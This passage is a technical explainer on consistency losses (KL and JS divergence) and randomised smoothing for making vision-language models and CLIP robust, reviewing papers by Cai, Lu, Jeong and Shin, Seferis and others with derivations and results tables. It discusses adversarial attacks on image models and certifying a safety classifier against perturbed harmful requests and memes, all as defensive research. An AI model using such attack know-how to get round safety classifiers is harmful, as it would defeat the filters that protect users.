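An influential early use of the JS penalty came from AugMix, a training method for image classifiers that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2019. AugMix applies short chains of simple operations, such as rotation and posterisation, to a photograph and blends the results with the original. Each training step uses the original and two blends, and the loss compares all three outputs with their average:

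$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{orig}}\|m) + \mathrm{KL}(p_1\|m) + \mathrm{KL}(p_2\|m)\Big), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{3}(p_{\text{orig}}+p_1+p_2)$$

Here *y* is the correct label, and *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the model's outputs for the two blends. The three-way divergence is at most ln 3, about 1.10. The supervised term uses only the original photograph, so the model learns from the blends only through the penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the penalty a large weight, λ = 12.

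Cai and colleagues use the two-way version with λ = 0.01 in the settings they list for LLaVA-1.5-7B. At that weight, the penalty can add at most 0.007 nats to the loss for each pair of outputs, so training depends almost entirely on the supervised term unless their code scales the penalty differently from their equation. They give these settings as an example for one model and may have used larger weights for the others.

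### Small disagreements

Equal values of λ do not put equal pressure on the model under KL and JS. Let *q* = *p* + *e*, where the changes *e<sub>k</sub>* are small and sum to zero. A second-order approximation gives:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{e_k^2}{p_k}, \qquad \mathrm{JS}(p,q) \approx \frac{1}{8}\sum_k \frac{e_k^2}{p_k}$$

The average *m* is half as far from each distribution as the two distributions are from each other. Since the divergence grows with the square of the distance, halving the distance divides it by four. For example, if the perturbation slightly changes (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.88, 0.06, 0.06), the KL divergence is 0.0020 and the JS divergence is 0.0005.

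Replacing KL with JS while leaving λ unchanged also cuts the penalty to about a quarter of its strength, at least for small disagreements. Any difference in the results could come from the weaker penalty rather than the choice of divergence. A fairer test would start the JS run at four times the KL weight, or tune λ separately for each.

### Confident mistakes

The divergences differ much more when the perturbed output is confidently wrong. Training acts on the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is a logit for the perturbed input and *p* stays fixed, the gradients are:

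$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}{\partial z_i} = q_i - p_i$$

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)}{\partial z_i} = q_i\Big(\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} - \mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\Big)$$

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{JS}(p,q)}{\partial z_i} = \frac{q_i}{2}\Big(\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i} - \mathrm{KL}(q\|m)\Big)$$

The next table shows the gradient on the correct class's logit in a two-class problem where the original output is (0.99, 0.01). A negative gradient means the update raises the logit.

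| Correct class's probability after the perturbation | KL(*p*‖*q*) | KL(*q*‖*p*) | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.090 | −0.216 | −0.029 |
| 0.5 | −0.490 | −1.149 | −0.134 |
| 0.1 | −0.890 | −0.611 | −0.107 |
| 0.01 | −0.980 | −0.091 | −0.023 |
| 0.001 | −0.989 | −0.011 | −0.003 |

KL(*p*‖*q*) pushes the model harder towards the correct class as its output gets worse. The JS gradient is strongest when the model is undecided and nearly vanishes when it is confidently wrong. In the last row, the JS divergence is 0.66, close to its maximum of 0.693, so a small change in the logits barely affects it. The gradient of KL(*q*‖*p*) shrinks in the same way because it also contains the factor *q<sub>i</sub>*, which is close to zero when the model has almost ruled out the correct class.

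Increasing λ is a poor solution because the JS gradient in the last row would need a weight almost 300 times larger to match that of KL(*p*‖*q*). That weight would make the JS gradient more than 90 times stronger than the KL gradient in the first row, where the model is still right.

Confident mistakes are also common under attack. Lu and colleagues measured the entropy of CLIP's predictions on 16 datasets. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many classes. On most of the datasets, optimised attacks reduced CLIP's accuracy and also lowered the entropy, which means CLIP became more certain. Misleading text may have a similar effect on models that generate answers, but Cai and colleagues' accuracy figures do not measure the models' confidence.

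A supervised term that covers the perturbed input makes up for the weak JS gradient. In the last row of the table, the supervised term's gradient on the same logit is 0.001 − 1 = −0.999. Cai and colleagues' models therefore receive a strong correction for confident mistakes with either divergence. AugMix's loss would not correct such mistakes strongly, but they are probably less frequent there because AugMix's blends are mild.

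A weak gradient can even be useful if the perturbation has changed the correct answer, because the two outputs should then differ. For the consistency benchmark *MM-R3*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to rephrase questions and a style-transfer network to redraw photographs as mosaics or paintings. They checked 300 of each by hand and found that 93% of the rephrasings and 86% of the restyled images kept their original meaning. A consistency penalty on the remaining pairs would train the model to ignore a real difference, and KL(*p*‖*q*) would do so more strongly than JS.

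### Generated answers

For a model that generates text, the loss compares the two distributions over the vocabulary at each token of the answer and takes the average. Cai and colleagues write the KL version as:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{L_A}\sum_{i=1}^{L_A}\sum_{v=1}^{V} p_{i,v}\ln\frac{p_{i,v}}{q_{i,v}}, \qquad p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{\ell_i^{\text{orig}}}{\tau}\Big),\quad q_i = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{\ell_i^{\text{pert}}}{\tau}\Big)$$

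*L<sub>A</sub>* is the number of tokens in the correct answer, *V* is the vocabulary size, and ℓ<sub>i</sub> are the logits at position *i*. As in ordinary fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, even if it would have generated different ones. This keeps the two sequences aligned, so position 3 of one answer corresponds to position 3 of the other.

Because the loss averages over the answer's tokens, disagreement at one token counts more in a short answer than in a long one. The answer to a multiple-choice question is nearly all one letter, so any disagreement about that letter counts in full. In a ten-token answer where only the name of the instrument is in doubt, a divergence of 1.19 at that token adds only 0.119 to the loss if the other nine positions agree. They often do, because the model receives the correct instrument name before it predicts the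 words that follow.

The temperature τ controls how much the less likely tokens matter. At τ = 1 the loss uses the model's ordinary probabilities, and higher values flatten both distributions before the comparison. With τ = 2, the distributions in the three-class example become roughly (0.68, 0.16, 0.16) and (0.28, 0.52, 0.20). KL(*p*‖*q*) falls from 1.19 to 0.38, and the gradient on the correct class's logit shrinks from −0.70 to −0.20. Raising the temperature thus weakens the penalty unless the developer multiplies the loss by τ² to compensate. Cai and colleagues' formula omits this factor, which makes no difference because they set τ to 1.

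One training step looks like this:

```
image2, prompt2 = perturb(image, prompt)         # must not change the correct answer

logits_orig = model(image,  prompt,  answer)     # one row of logits per answer token
logits_pert = model(image2, prompt2, answer)

supervised = (cross_entropy(logits_orig, answer)
              + cross_entropy(logits_pert, answer)) / 2

p = softmax(logits_orig / tau)
q = softmax(logits_pert / tau)
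p = stop_gradient(p)                             # optional
consistency = average over answer tokens of D(p, q)

loss = supervised + lam * consistency
update the trainable weights using the gradient of loss
```

The first line requires the developer to know which part of the input is irrelevant to the question. In Cai and colleagues' batches, a quarter of the original examples are photographs to classify and another quarter are text-only questions. The other half are ordinary questions about images, where both the image and the text matter, and the consistency loss doesn't cover these.

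The KL term adds little training time. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight A100 processors in 4 hours without the term and in 4 to 4.5 hours with it. The difference is probably small because the perturbed examples were already in the batch and the model had to process them anyway. Training time would likely increase more for a developer who starts from ordinary fine-tuning, with no perturbed copies.

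### The direction of KL and the clean output

The choice between KL(*p*‖*q*) and KL(*q*‖*p*) matters most when more than one answer is plausible. Suppose a photograph shows an animal that could be a wolf or a dog, and the model's clean output *p* gives each a probability of 0.49, with 0.02 left for everything else. After a perturbation, the output *q* gives 0.97 to wolf, 0.01 to dog and 0.02 to the rest. KL(*p*‖*q*) is 1.57, because *q* gives very little probability to dog, which was likely under *p*. KL(*q*‖*p*) is 0.62, because *q* puts most of its probability on wolf, which was also likely under *p*. For this reason, researchers describe KL(*p*‖*q*), or forward KL, as mode-covering and KL(*q*‖*p*), or reverse KL, as mode-seeking.

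The gradient of forward KL, *q<sub>i</sub>* − *p<sub>i</sub>*, has the same form as the gradient of the supervised loss, with the clean output in place of the correct label. The model therefore trains on the perturbed input with its whole clean prediction as the target, including the probability it gave to less likely answers. Cai and colleagues use forward KL in their formula.

Both distributions come from the same model, so an update can also reduce the divergence by making the clean output more like the perturbed one. A developer can prevent this by stopping the gradient at the clean output, so that the update treats *p* as a constant. The table shows the gradient on the correct class's logit for each input without this step.

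| Divergence | Clean input, three-class example | Perturbed input, three-class example | Clean input, confident mistake | Perturbed input, confident mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(*p*‖*q*) | +0.285 | −0.700 | +0.114 | −0.989 |
| KL(*q*‖*p*) | +0.700 | −0.624 | +0.989 | −0.011 |
| JS | +0.077 | −0.127 | +0.023 | −0.003 |

The positive numbers mean that the update lowers the correct class's logit on the clean input. With forward KL, most of the gradient still goes to the perturbed output. With reverse KL, when the model is confidently wrong on the perturbed input, almost all of the gradient goes to the clean output, and the easiest way to reduce the loss is to lower the model's confidence in the correct class. JS has the same imbalance on confident mistakes, though both of its gradients are small. Stopping the gradient through the clean output is therefore most important for reverse KL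 and JS, particularly when the clean input has no supervised loss.

Even with a stopped gradient, an update that changes the model's answer to the perturbed input usually changes its answer to the clean input too, because both use the same weights. A developer who needs a fixed target can compute *p* with a frozen copy of the model saved before fine-tuning. That copy has not learned the new task, so this works only if its answers are already good.

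There is also a case for letting gradients pass through both outputs. If the clean answer is wrong and the perturbed answer is right, stopping the gradient at the clean output means the loss pulls the right answer towards the wrong one, but not the reverse. The equations in Cai and colleagues' and Lu and colleagues' papers do not mark a stopped gradient, so anyone reproducing either method would need to check the code to see whether it uses one.

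### Forward and reverse KL on CLIP

Lu and colleagues (December 2025) tested the two directions of KL on CLIP. They fine-tuned only the image encoder, on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The supervised term trained the model to match each attacked image with the text for its correct class. They added a KL penalty between the clean and attacked outputs, using one direction at a time.

They also compared two descriptions of the output. Softmax keeps only the differences between CLIP's similarity scores. If an attack lowers an image's similarity to every class text by the same amount, the softmax probabilities stay exactly the same. Lu and colleagues therefore converted the similarities into the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities:

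$$\alpha_k = \exp\Big(\frac{\cos(v, t_k)+1}{\tau'}\Big)$$

Here *v* is the image embedding, *t<sub>k</sub>* is the text embedding for class *k*, and τ′ is a constant set to 0.07. Dividing each α<sub>k</sub> by their sum gives the class probabilities. The sum measures the model's total evidence across all classes. For instance, α = (18, 1, 1) and α = (180, 10, 10) both give probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, but the second represents ten times as much evidence. A KL penalty on softmax outputs would be zero for this pair, but a penalty on the Dirichlet distributions would not.

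The table shows average accuracy (%) across 16 datasets. The attacks had a budget of 1/255. CW is an optimisation-based attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, and AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks.

| Training loss | Clean | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised term only | 43.83 | 29.86 | 29.25 | 28.74 |
| + KL(clean‖attacked), softmax | 45.03 | 30.12 | 29.61 | 29.13 |
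| + KL(attacked‖clean), softmax | 45.05 | 29.98 | 29.28 | 28.80 |
| + KL(clean‖attacked), Dirichlet | 36.72 | 25.01 | 24.66 | 24.36 |
| + KL(attacked‖clean), Dirichlet | 54.17 | 32.20 | 31.41 | 30.58 |

On softmax outputs, the direction of the KL loss hardly mattered. Clean accuracy differed by 0.02 points, and forward KL was ahead by at most 0.33 points under attack. That lead could easily be chance, and the table doesn't report variation between runs. On Dirichlet distributions, reverse KL was 17.45 points better on clean images and 6.22 points better under AutoAttack, while forward KL was worse than no penalty.

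Lu and colleagues attribute the advantage of reverse KL to its mode-seeking behaviour, which lets the model assign little evidence to irrelevant classes. That explanation may be correct for Dirichlet distributions, but the softmax results give no reason to prefer reverse KL for an ordinary classifier. The comparison may also depend on λ, because the right weight for one penalty could be far too high for another. They tried five values for their final method but do not report in the ablation whether they tuned λ for the other three penalties.

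Two details of the paper need checking before using these numbers. According to the ablation's caption, training used one-step attacks, but the ablation's last row is identical to the main results for two-step training, so it probably used two steps as well. Lu and colleagues also set the penalty's weight λ to 10<sup>5</sup>/β and describe β as the upper limit of the exponent in their formula for α. That limit is 2/τ′, or about 28.6, but their formula for β gives about 1.9, so λ differs by a factor of 15 depending on which value is used.

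Lu and colleagues also tested their method on MS-COCO, whose photographs usually contain several objects. They scored each model's three highest-ranked classes using F1, which combines the share of those classes that were correct with the share of correct classes that the model found. Under a CW attack with a budget of 2/255, their method scored 31.78, while TeCoA, an earlier method that trains only on the correct label, scored 25.16. On clean images, the scores were 42.07 and 34.14. The Dirichlet penalty seems to preserve some of CLIP's information about secondary objects, which a single correct label leaves out. But at 4/255, TeCoA had the higher mean average precision, a measure of the whole ranking, with 17.63 against 14.61.

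### Agreement without correctness

A divergence of zero means only that the two outputs are the same. The next table shows the loss for a four-option question in four situations. In these examples, a confident output gives one option a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and the supervised term covers only the clean input.

| Model's output | Supervised term | KL(*p*‖*q*) | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
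| Confident and right on both inputs | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 for every option on both inputs | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident in the same wrong option on both inputs | 4.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Right on the clean input, wrong on the perturbed one | 0.03 | 4.39 | 0.62 |

The penalty is the same for the first three rows. Only the supervised term discourages vague or wrong answers, and it can do so only if λ is not too large. If λ were above 0.31 for KL or 2.2 for JS, a model in the last row could reduce its total loss by becoming completely uninformative. Being right on both inputs is still the best solution, but a model that has trouble learning this may drift towards vague answers during training. A developer can detect the drift by monitoring clean accuracy and the average confidence of the clean predictions.

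If the supervised term also covers the perturbed input, the last row has a high loss even without a consistency penalty, since the cross-entropy there is 4.61. The penalty then has a smaller effect, mainly on how the model distributes the remaining probability and whether it is equally confident on both inputs.

Agreement and accuracy can differ widely even in models that have had no such training. In one test from *MM-R3*, Chou and colleagues hid an object in a photograph behind masks of different colours and shapes and asked models what the object was. BLIP-2, an open model, gave similar answers for different masks 82.4% of the time, but only 27.9% of its answers were correct. Gemini was correct 55.3% of the time with a consistency of only 45.2%, so a developer who chose between the two by consistency alone would pick the less accurate model. BLIP-2's consistency was still 77.8% among its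 wrong answers, which means it was repeating much the same mistakes.

Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, trained for agreement without using any correct answers. For each test question, their method takes several versions of the input with the same meaning, updates the model's weights a few times, and then generates the answers. One loss reduces the differences between the output distributions for these versions, and the other trains the model on its own most common answer. The table gives the results for Qwen2-VL-7B, in per cent.

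| Task | Consistency before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased questions | 65.78 → 93.60 | 66.72 → 72.14 |
| Restyled images | 61.67 → 99.14 | 21.13 → 22.58 |
| Hidden objects | 34.58 → 99.53 | 29.09 → 30.42 |

Consistency rose to nearly 100% on restyled images and hidden objects, but accuracy rose by less than two points. Accuracy improved more on rephrased questions, where the model was already right about two thirds of the time. This would be expected if the updates pull the model towards its most common answer, which corrects occasional mistakes when most of the answers are right but otherwise spreads the mistake to the remaining versions of the input. The accuracy figures for restyled images are probably too low, because the model describes a place in its own words and the scoring requires a matching phrase.

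A separate run with LLaVA-Next used only the loss that compares the distributions. Consistency on hidden objects rose from 31.37% to 55.56%, but accuracy fell from 32.68% to 28.10%. On rephrased questions, consistency barely changed and accuracy fell from 61.44% to 59.48%. Sentence similarity to the correct answers rose on both tasks, so the lower accuracy may partly reflect different wording. The sample also appears to have been small, because the baselines differ greatly from those in the main results.

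That loss uses the cross-entropy between the two outputs instead of KL or JS divergence. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the first distribution, so it falls when the model becomes more confident as well as when the outputs agree. The model can no longer minimize the loss by spreading probability evenly, but it can still do so by giving the same confident wrong answer on every input, which only correct labels can rule out.

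Poor clean outputs limit how much a consistency loss can help, even when training also uses labels. Lu and colleagues' method had higher average accuracy under attack than TeCoA, which trains on labels alone, but it did much worse on two specialised datasets. Under AutoAttack, it scored 2.26% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, while TeCoA scored 11.42%. On PCAM, where the model has to decide whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, it scored 29.51% and TeCoA scored 46.79%. The original CLIP scores only 52.08% on clean PCAM images, barely better than guessing between the two options. Lu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's clean outputs contain too little reliable information about such images for the penalty to preserve.

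The supervised term is also limited, because it can correct the model only on labelled training examples. Neither dataset was used in fine-tuning, so their labels could not correct poor outputs on clean images. Before using a model on unfamiliar images, a developer should measure its clean accuracy on a labelled sample of them. If that accuracy is poor, a consistency loss will mostly make the model repeat the same mistakes when the images are perturbed.

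## Training with random noise and randomised smoothing

Researchers sometimes use the name "randomised smoothing" loosely for random noise training. Both methods add Gaussian noise, but randomised smoothing also takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input at prediction time, which can be used to prove that no change below a certain size would alter the result. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (Li, Gan and Liu, 2020) cites randomised smoothing as the inspiration for plain noise training, which has no such guarantee.

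### Noise during training

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the usual training objective for noisy images. With *y<sub>i</sub>* for the correct answer, it is:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\eta,\,t_i),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the image, *t<sub>i</sub>* the text, and σ the standard deviation of the noise η. The paper offers as a conjecture that this training preserves clean accuracy and improves resistance to attacks. Its argument is that the noise averages to zero, so the expected gradient stays centred on the gradient for the clean image. That would be exactly true only if the gradient changed linearly with the noise. The loss itself has a second-order term:

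$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[L(x+\eta)\big] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\nabla_x^2 L(x)$$

The extra term penalises the curvature of the loss, summed over all directions in which the image could change. It can make the model less sensitive to noise but can also reduce its accuracy on clean images.

A model can classify nearly all noisy copies of an image correctly and still fail under an attack that is much harder to see, because the attacker needs to find only one direction in which a small change causes an error. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If they range from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes) of about 97, while a change of 4/255 in every value has an L2 norm of only 6.1. But the noise is spread over all directions, and it typically moves the image by about 0.25 along any direction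 chosen in advance. The attack moves the image by 6.1 along the direction the attacker found.

### Gaussian and learned noise in 2020

Li and colleagues compared Gaussian noise with adversarial noise on UNITER, a vision-and-language model older than CLIP. They added the noise to embeddings, as Cai and colleagues later did in one of their training runs. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 and affected half of the examples in each batch. To produce the adversarial noise, a small network learned to turn Gaussian samples into perturbations that raised UNITER's loss, while UNITER trained to lower it. Their full method, MANGO, also hides random parts of the image and inserts mask tokens into the question.

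The table gives their results without this masking. VQA-LOL consists of yes-or-no questions with added logical combinations. The IV-VQA figure is the prediction change rate, so lower is better. The other figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Noise in training | VQA-Rephrasings | VQA-LOL Compose | VQA-LOL Supplement | IV-VQA changes | VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.56 | 54.54 | 50.00 | 8.47 | 47.29 |
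| Gaussian, image | 65.17 | 54.46 | 50.68 | 8.45 | 47.29 |
| Learned, image | 65.42 | 54.59 | 52.54 | 7.52 | 47.38 |
| Gaussian, text | 64.73 | 53.66 | 54.59 | 8.46 | 46.59 |
| Learned, text | 65.36 | 54.12 | 52.95 | 7.99 | 47.09 |

Adding Gaussian noise to the image embeddings changed the scores little. Adding it to the text embeddings raised one score by 4.6 points and lowered two others. Learned noise did better than Gaussian noise in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was VQA-LOL Supplement with text noise, although Li and colleagues describe learned noise as better throughout.

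Part of the advantage of learned noise may come from the consistency loss or from the milder perturbation, because the comparison held neither constant. The loss for learned noise also included the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs, in both directions, while the loss for Gaussian noise did not. Li and colleagues scaled the learned perturbations to an L2 norm of 1, whereas Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has a norm of about 14 on a word embedding of 768 values, the size used in the smaller version of UNITER. None of the benchmarks involved an optimised attack, and Li and colleagues state that they did not study adversarial robustness.

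### How a vote certifies a radius

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard certification procedure in 2019. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, ran it with these settings:

1. Choose a noise level σ. Run the model on 100 noisy copies of the input and take its most common answer as the candidate class.
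2. Run the model on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate class.
3. Use the count to compute *p*, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy receives that class. The Clopper-Pearson method gives a bound that is too high in at most 0.1% of cases.
4. If *p* is above ½, return the class and the certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

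Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Step 2 uses new copies because a class that won the first vote partly by luck would otherwise get too high an estimate.

The formula follows from a worst-case argument. If an attacker changes the input by δ, all its noisy copies move by δ as well. The procedure doesn't know which noisy copies the model gets wrong, so it assumes the most harmful arrangement, in which they all lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The candidate class then still receives at least this share of the votes:

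$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the guaranteed share is 0.91 after a change of length 0.25 and 0.63 after a change of length 0.5. It falls to ½ at a length of about 0.58, which is the certified radius.

The proof makes no assumptions about the network and holds for any attack within the radius. But it covers only the vote, so a single run of the model has no guarantee. A certificate also does not show that the class is correct, so researchers report certified accuracy at a radius *r*, the share of test items for which the vote is correct and the certified radius is at least *r*.

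### What the radius covers

Changing every value of a 224 by 224 image by 4/255 produces a perturbation with a norm of 6.1, far above a radius of 0.58. If the change is spread evenly over the image, that radius allows only 0.38/255 per value, which is less than one brightness level. The radius covers changes of 4/255 only if the attacker alters at most about 1,375 of the 150,528 values.

More noise increases the radius but makes the image harder to recognise. Covering the whole 4/255 budget at *p* = 0.99 would require σ = 2.6, more than twice the range from black to white. At σ = 1.0, even a unanimous vote would not cover the budget. If all 100,000 copies receive the same class, *p* is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ, so the certified radius is at most 3.81.

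The same budget is easier to certify on small images. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a ten-category dataset, are 32 by 32 pixels, so a change of 4/255 in every value has a norm of only 0.87. A good result on CIFAR-10 therefore does not imply useful protection at the resolutions that CLIP and LLaVA accept.

### Consistency across noisy copies

The certificate is only as good as the votes, so developers train the underlying classifier on noisy images to raise *p*. Jeong and Shin add a consistency term. For each training image they draw *m* noisy copies, compute the outputs *q*<sub>1</sub>, …, *q<sub>m</sub>*, and compare each output with the average, *q̄*:

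$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\mathrm{CE}(y,q_i) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(\bar q,q_i)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{CE}(\bar q,q_i) = \mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,q_i) + H(\bar q)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, with the target written first, and *H* is the entropy. AugMix's penalty uses the opposite order, KL(*q<sub>i</sub>*‖*q̄*), which has an upper limit. Jeong and Shin's KL(*q̄*‖*q<sub>i</sub>*) has no upper limit, so the loss can be large when the model gives a class almost no probability on one copy but favours it on the others.

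The entropy term discourages vague answers. When Jeong and Shin used KL alone with a large λ, the predictions often became almost uniform.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The zeros reflect the limit of 3.81σ.

| σ | Training | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1.0 | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian noise | 76.6 | 42.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | + consistency, λ = 20 | 75.9 | 57.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
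| 0.50 | Gaussian noise | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | + consistency, λ = 10 | 64.8 | 50.9 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 0 |
| 0.50 | + consistency, λ = 20 | 59.0 | 48.7 | 37.8 | 27.0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | Gaussian noise | 47.2 | 34.0 | 21.6 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.00 | + consistency, λ = 10 | 47.1 | 38.1 | 29.2 | 21.9 | 15.6 |

At σ = 0.5, a weight of 10 raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 14.4 points and lowered accuracy at radius zero by only 0.9. Doubling the weight raised accuracy at radius 1.0 by another 1.4 points but lowered it at radius zero by 5.8. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a weight of 40 often produced a classifier that returned the largest possible radius for every input, even when its accuracy was no better than chance.

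The certified radius also depends on which outputs the loss compares. Stability training, an older method, applies the supervised term to the clean image and penalises disagreement between the clean output and a noisy one. At σ = 0.5 its average certified radius was 0.521, slightly below the 0.525 from training with Gaussian noise alone, while Jeong and Shin's loss reached 0.737. They argue that stability training makes the task harder by requiring good predictions on both clean and noisy images. The smoothed classifier uses only predictions on noisy copies, so accuracy on the clean image has little benefit here. For a developer who plans to run the model once per input, predictions on clean images matter more than predictions on noisy ones.

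The gains were smaller on ImageNet. On a sample of 500 images at σ = 0.5, the consistency loss raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 37% to 41% but lowered it at radius zero from 57% to 54%. SmoothAdv, which combines smoothing with adversarial training, reached 43% at radius 1.0 and 54% at radius zero. Jeong and Shin's method trained much faster than SmoothAdv, at least on CIFAR-10, where it took 8.7 hours on one processor and SmoothAdv took 23.1. Training with Gaussian noise alone took 4.6 hours.

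Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, reuse this idea to fine-tune image classifiers. They train a vision transformer, without class labels, to give similar representations to the same image at neighbouring noise levels. They then fine-tune it separately for each σ with a supervised term, a cross-entropy between its outputs for two noisy copies of an image, and an entropy penalty. Training from scratch with these three terms was difficult, apparently because the model had to learn useful features and noise consistency at the same time.

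The larger model from Lei and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 77.4% at radius zero and 51.2% at radius 1.0 on 500 ImageNet images. They list 55% and 44% for Jeong and Shin's method, although Jeong and Shin's own best figures are 54% and 41%. The improvement cannot be credited to the consistency loss, because Lei and colleagues also changed the architecture and added the pre-training stage. The result does suggest that enforcing consistency across noisy copies works better when the model's representations already tolerate noise. These experiments do not show whether CLIP's pre-training provides a good enough start.

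### Voting on free-form answers

A vote needs classes, but a model such as LLaVA may word the same answer differently for every noisy copy. For multiple-choice questions, the option letter can serve as the class. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the vote to free-form answers with a second model, called an oracle. The oracle can label each answer as harmful or harmless, or map it to one of a robot's permitted actions. More generally, it can compare each new answer with those already counted and add a vote to the first one with the same meaning. If none matches, the new answer starts its own class.

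The oracle can make mistakes. Seferis and colleagues consider two classes and assume that the oracle confuses them equally often in both directions, with probability *e*. If the true share of votes for a class is *p* and the oracle reports *q*, then:

$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e, \qquad p = \frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

With *q* = 0.90 and *e* = 0.05, the true share is 0.944. Random errors of this kind make a majority look smaller than it is, so a user who doesn't know *e* can safely use *q*, as long as *q* is above ½.

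This reasoning fails if the errors go mostly in one direction. Suppose 60% of the answers are harmless, and the oracle labels all of them correctly but also labels a fifth of the harmful ones as harmless. The measured harmless share is then 68%, and at σ = 0.5 the calculated radius is 0.23 instead of the correct 0.13. The certificate still holds for the combined label from the model and oracle, but it no longer establishes how stable the true class is.

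Seferis and colleagues tested only the harmful-or-harmless version. They gave LLaVA 1.6 (LLaVA-Next) a set of harmful requests with an image, using noise with σ = 0.5. Gemma 2, a language model from Google, judged the answers. With 100 noisy copies, the average certified radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 copies and half of the radius with 10,000. The confidence bound alone would produce similar ratios, since unanimous votes give radii of 1.50σ for 100 copies, 2.46σ for 1,000 and 3.20σ for 10,000. For one request they plotted, they could not certify a radius because most answers were harmful.

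On four A100 processors, certification took about 1.6 seconds with up to 50 copies, 2.8 seconds with 100 and 38 seconds with 1,000. Using 100 copies may therefore be fast enough for some uses, though the guarantee would be smaller. The experiments do not show how often a vote would be correct on ordinary image questions, and the certificate does not cover changes to the prompt.

### Changes to the image and text together

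A prediction with separate certificates for the image and the text can still flip when both change. An image change within its certified radius might lower the winning class's share of the vote from 0.90 to 0.51, and a permitted text change might do the same. Together they could push it below ½. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates a joint certificate from the worst case over noisy image-text pairs. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image, replaces some tokens at random, and finds how much the image can change, for a given number of changed tokens, without changing the winning class.

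They tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, using memes whose image and text were each safe alone but unsafe together. Among the 100 examples for which at least one method certified a non-trivial change, the joint method's average image radius was 3.76 when an attacker could also append one token, compared with 3.99 for smoothing the image alone. The joint method tolerated an average of 3.07 appended tokens, but only 0.33 changed tokens when the attacker could alter any part of the prompt. Misleading descriptions like those in Cai and colleagues' tests are far longer.

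The large image radii also depend on an unusual voting rule. The smoothed model labels content unsafe if the probability of an unsafe verdict exceeds τ = 4.6 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, instead of ½. For image changes alone, the radius becomes:

$$R = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

The low threshold adds 3.91σ to every radius. Four unsafe verdicts among 10,000 noisy copies are enough to certify the label at radius zero. A threshold this low may be reasonable for a filter that must not miss unsafe content, but it makes false alarms more likely. The radii are also not comparable with those from a majority vote. On one H100 processor, certification with 10,000 copies took about 156 seconds per item for the image alone and 500 seconds for all combinations of image and text changes.

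### Attacked images under small noise

It might seem that a little random noise would disrupt an attack, because the attacker tuned the perturbation so precisely. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, found the opposite for CLIP. They added uniform random noise *n* to an image and measured how far its embedding moved, relative to the embedding's length:

$$\rho = \frac{\|\phi(x+n)-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

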